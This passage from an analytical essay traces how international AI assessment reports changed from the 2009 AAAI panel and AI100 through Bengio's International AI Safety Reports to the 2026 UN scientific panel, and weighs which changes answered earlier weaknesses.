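The British planning documents do not mention the earlier AI panels. The Bletchley mandate refers to work by the United Nations, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, but not to AAAI or AI100. The UK government's February 2024 rules name no earlier AI panel either. The opening sections of *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, mention existing international initiatives but not the earlier panels.

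That paper is a more likely ancestor of the Interim Report than anything from 2009. It covers current capabilities, then how these might improve, then the risks, and the Interim Report largely follows the same order. Bengio reviewed the paper, as did Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid, who all became senior advisers to the Interim Report.

Officials seldom include a history of the subject in short policy documents, so the lack of any mention of the 2009 panel is weak evidence that it had no influence. Thomas Dietterich had been on the panel, and Stuart Russell had cited its report. Both advised on the Interim Report and could have passed on lessons informally, but no published account shows that they did.

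### Sources, dissent and timing

The British source rules allow work without peer review because the field moves fast. The 2009 panel had a different problem. Its chairs cited almost nothing, so they did not need a rule about which sources to accept. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating the British rules as a reaction to the 2009 panel.

The rule on dissent fits the earlier fault better, but this link is also unsupported. In 2009, the chairs' phrase "overall skeptical" hid any minority view. Under the later rule, only the nominees of governments and international bodies could record a differing view. If the designers had meant to correct the 2009 fault, they would probably have given the scientists that right. They more likely wanted to let 30 governments disagree without blocking publication.

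The timing mostly followed the diplomatic calendar. Under the rules, the first two publications were due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024, and the UK government tied them to summits in South Korea and France. The second publication missed its deadline but still came out before the French summit. Bommasani notes that the climate panel has produced only six assessment reports in 37 years, so it cannot have been the model for this pace.

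Bengio introduced the Key Updates because one publication a year was too slow, and he stressed the rapid change in capabilities again in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The updates are therefore a documented correction of the series' own schedule, not a response to AAAI's failure to issue a final report.

| Change | Earlier weakness | Main rival cause | Verdict |
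|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 as a standing study | The 2009 panel was a single one-year study | Faster progress in AI | Documented |
| AI100's host university, with ethicists and lawyers | The 2009 panel lacked their expertise | Stability of a university | Plausible |
| Footnotes in AI100's first report | No references in 2009 | Academic habit and a larger literature | Plausible |
| Fuller treatment of loss of control | Scepticism without stated grounds | Faster progress, especially in perception | Unsupported |
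| Rules on sources | No references in 2009 | Pace of the field and the IPCC's example | Unsupported |
| Right to record dissent | Minority views hidden in 2009 | Need to accommodate governments | Unsupported |
| Yearly editions | No final report from the 2009 panel | Summits and the pace of the field | Unsupported |
| Key Updates | One edition a year was too slow | None clearly stronger | Documented, within the series |

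"Unsupported" does not mean disproved. A private email or an interview with one of the officials could change several of these verdicts.

### From the Interim Report to the 2025 Report

The evidence is better for corrections within Bengio's series, because he published a list of possible improvements before making them. In a note at the end of the Interim Report, he explained that, for lack of time, the report had omitted some important issues and covered others only briefly. The table compares some of his aims with the next edition.

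| Aim in May 2024 | In the 2025 Report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take more research into account | References rose from 861 to 1,366 | Met |
| Be more explicit about how convincing individual studies are | More emphasis on gaps in the evidence, but no ratings | Partly met |
| Seek evidence from companies and more civil society groups | 14 companies and 19 civil society groups reviewed it | Met |
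| Say more about AI's environmental effects | Section grew from at most 2 pages to about 11 | Met |
| Say more about unequal access to AI's benefits | Section grew from about 1 page to 4, but with a title limited to research and development | Partly met |

The main text became about two and a half times as long overall, but the section on the environment grew much faster than the rest.

Inviting companies to take part addressed the Interim Report's lack of information from industry but weakened its safeguard against conflicts of interest. Bengio had kept private-sector representatives out of that report to avoid such conflicts, though Japan's nominee to the advisory panel was the chief technology officer of Sony. He then decided that companies knew too much to leave out, since they had driven most recent advances and had also published research on reducing risks.

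These changes count as documented, but the documents mostly show Bengio correcting faults he had found himself. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, he thanked the outside reviewers for making the report more comprehensive but did not say what they had asked for. The new eight-page section on open-weight models, for example, was not among the possible improvements he had listed. Meta and Hugging Face, which had a commercial interest in such models, were among the new reviewers. The two companies may have asked for the section, or the writers may have seen the need for it themselves.

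The published dissent seems to have had less effect. The contents page of the 2025 Report lists no section on education or human rights assessments, two of the subjects Ciarán Seoighe had asked for.

### Why the 2026 Report narrowed

Bengio and colleagues reversed some of this expansion in the 2026 edition by limiting the report to emerging risks. In his foreword, Bengio described this as one of several changes to make the report more useful and accessible. He argued that rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work. He mentioned "extensive consultation" but did not name the people consulted.

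Other researchers had already proposed a similar division of labour. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found two promising ways to build scientific consensus: a UN panel that would report on both risks and benefits, and a continuation of Bengio's report focused on the risks of advanced AI. The narrower scope was also closer to the Bletchley mandate, which called for a "narrowly defined scope" covering the latest research on frontier models.

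Only one of the documented reasons for narrowing the report concerns a weakness of the 2025 Report. If the changes were meant to make the report more accessible, the 2025 edition was presumably too hard to use. The other reasons are about where the writers could be most useful, and do not imply that the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment were poor.

Those four sections had taken up about 29 pages. The main text shrank by about 73 pages, so the new edition must also have cut or condensed a good deal of other material. For example, it has no separate section on market concentration or on the global divide in AI research and development. It adds sections on risks to human autonomy and on building society's resilience, so "emerging risks" is a fairly flexible category.

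In 2024, Bengio singled out the environment and unequal access to AI as needing more detail. The 2025 report gave each a section, but the 2026 edition dropped both sections. The timing was awkward because the organisers were about to present the new edition at a summit in India. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword, under the heading "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", that AI safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the global South.

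Leaving subjects to the UN Panel was also risky, because the General Assembly had not yet appointed the panel's members when the 2026 Report came out. Five months later, the panel's own report covered some of those subjects. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains, one of which includes the environment and another human rights. But the panel's whole report is 58 pages long, so it could not cover the four subjects in as much detail as the 29 pages it would have had to replace.

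### What was lost

The 2009 report takes about ten minutes to read, so its chairs produced the easily digested text they wanted. The main text of the 2025 Report is over 200 pages long, and most officials will never read it, but they can read its two pages of key findings or its ten-page executive summary. The extra length is therefore a modest drawback. It matters most when a reader doubts a finding in the summary and has to search a long chapter for the evidence.

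The International AI Safety Report deliberately leaves out recommendations. In 2014 Horvitz expected each AI100 panel to provide "assessments and recommendations", and the 2016 panel did so. The International AI Safety Report describes safety techniques that governments could require and explains the limits of each, but it cannot tell a minister which to choose. It was probably worth giving up recommendations to gain the support of 30 governments, since ministers can get advice from many other places, while an assessment that so many countries have agreed to support is much rarer.

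Separating benefits from risks is a more serious loss. Horvitz asked the 2009 panel to consider both the opportunities ahead and the possible "rough edges", and he planned AI100 along the same lines. Bengio states that the 2025 Report does not aim to assess AI's benefits comprehensively. A minister deciding whether to delay an AI system for diagnosing cancer needs to know how many patients it might save as well as how it might fail. Even a very careful report on risks alone may lead the minister to underestimate the harm of delay.

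The UN Panel brought AI's benefits and risks back together. Its report has "opportunities, risks and impacts" in its subtitle, and one of the seven domains covers uses of AI in science, health, education and agriculture. This may have been a response to the narrower focus of earlier reports led by Bengio, the panel's co-chair. But a political explanation is at least as good. According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers had recommended covering benefits to engage as many UN member states as possible. It is therefore only plausible that the change was meant to answer an earlier weakness.

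Covering both subjects also lets scientists examine how they are connected. According to Xinhua, Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, told the press that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". To test that claim, the panel would have to study what companies are building, who gains from it and who is harmed. Its first report had little room for this, with 58 pages for seven domains, or about eight pages each.
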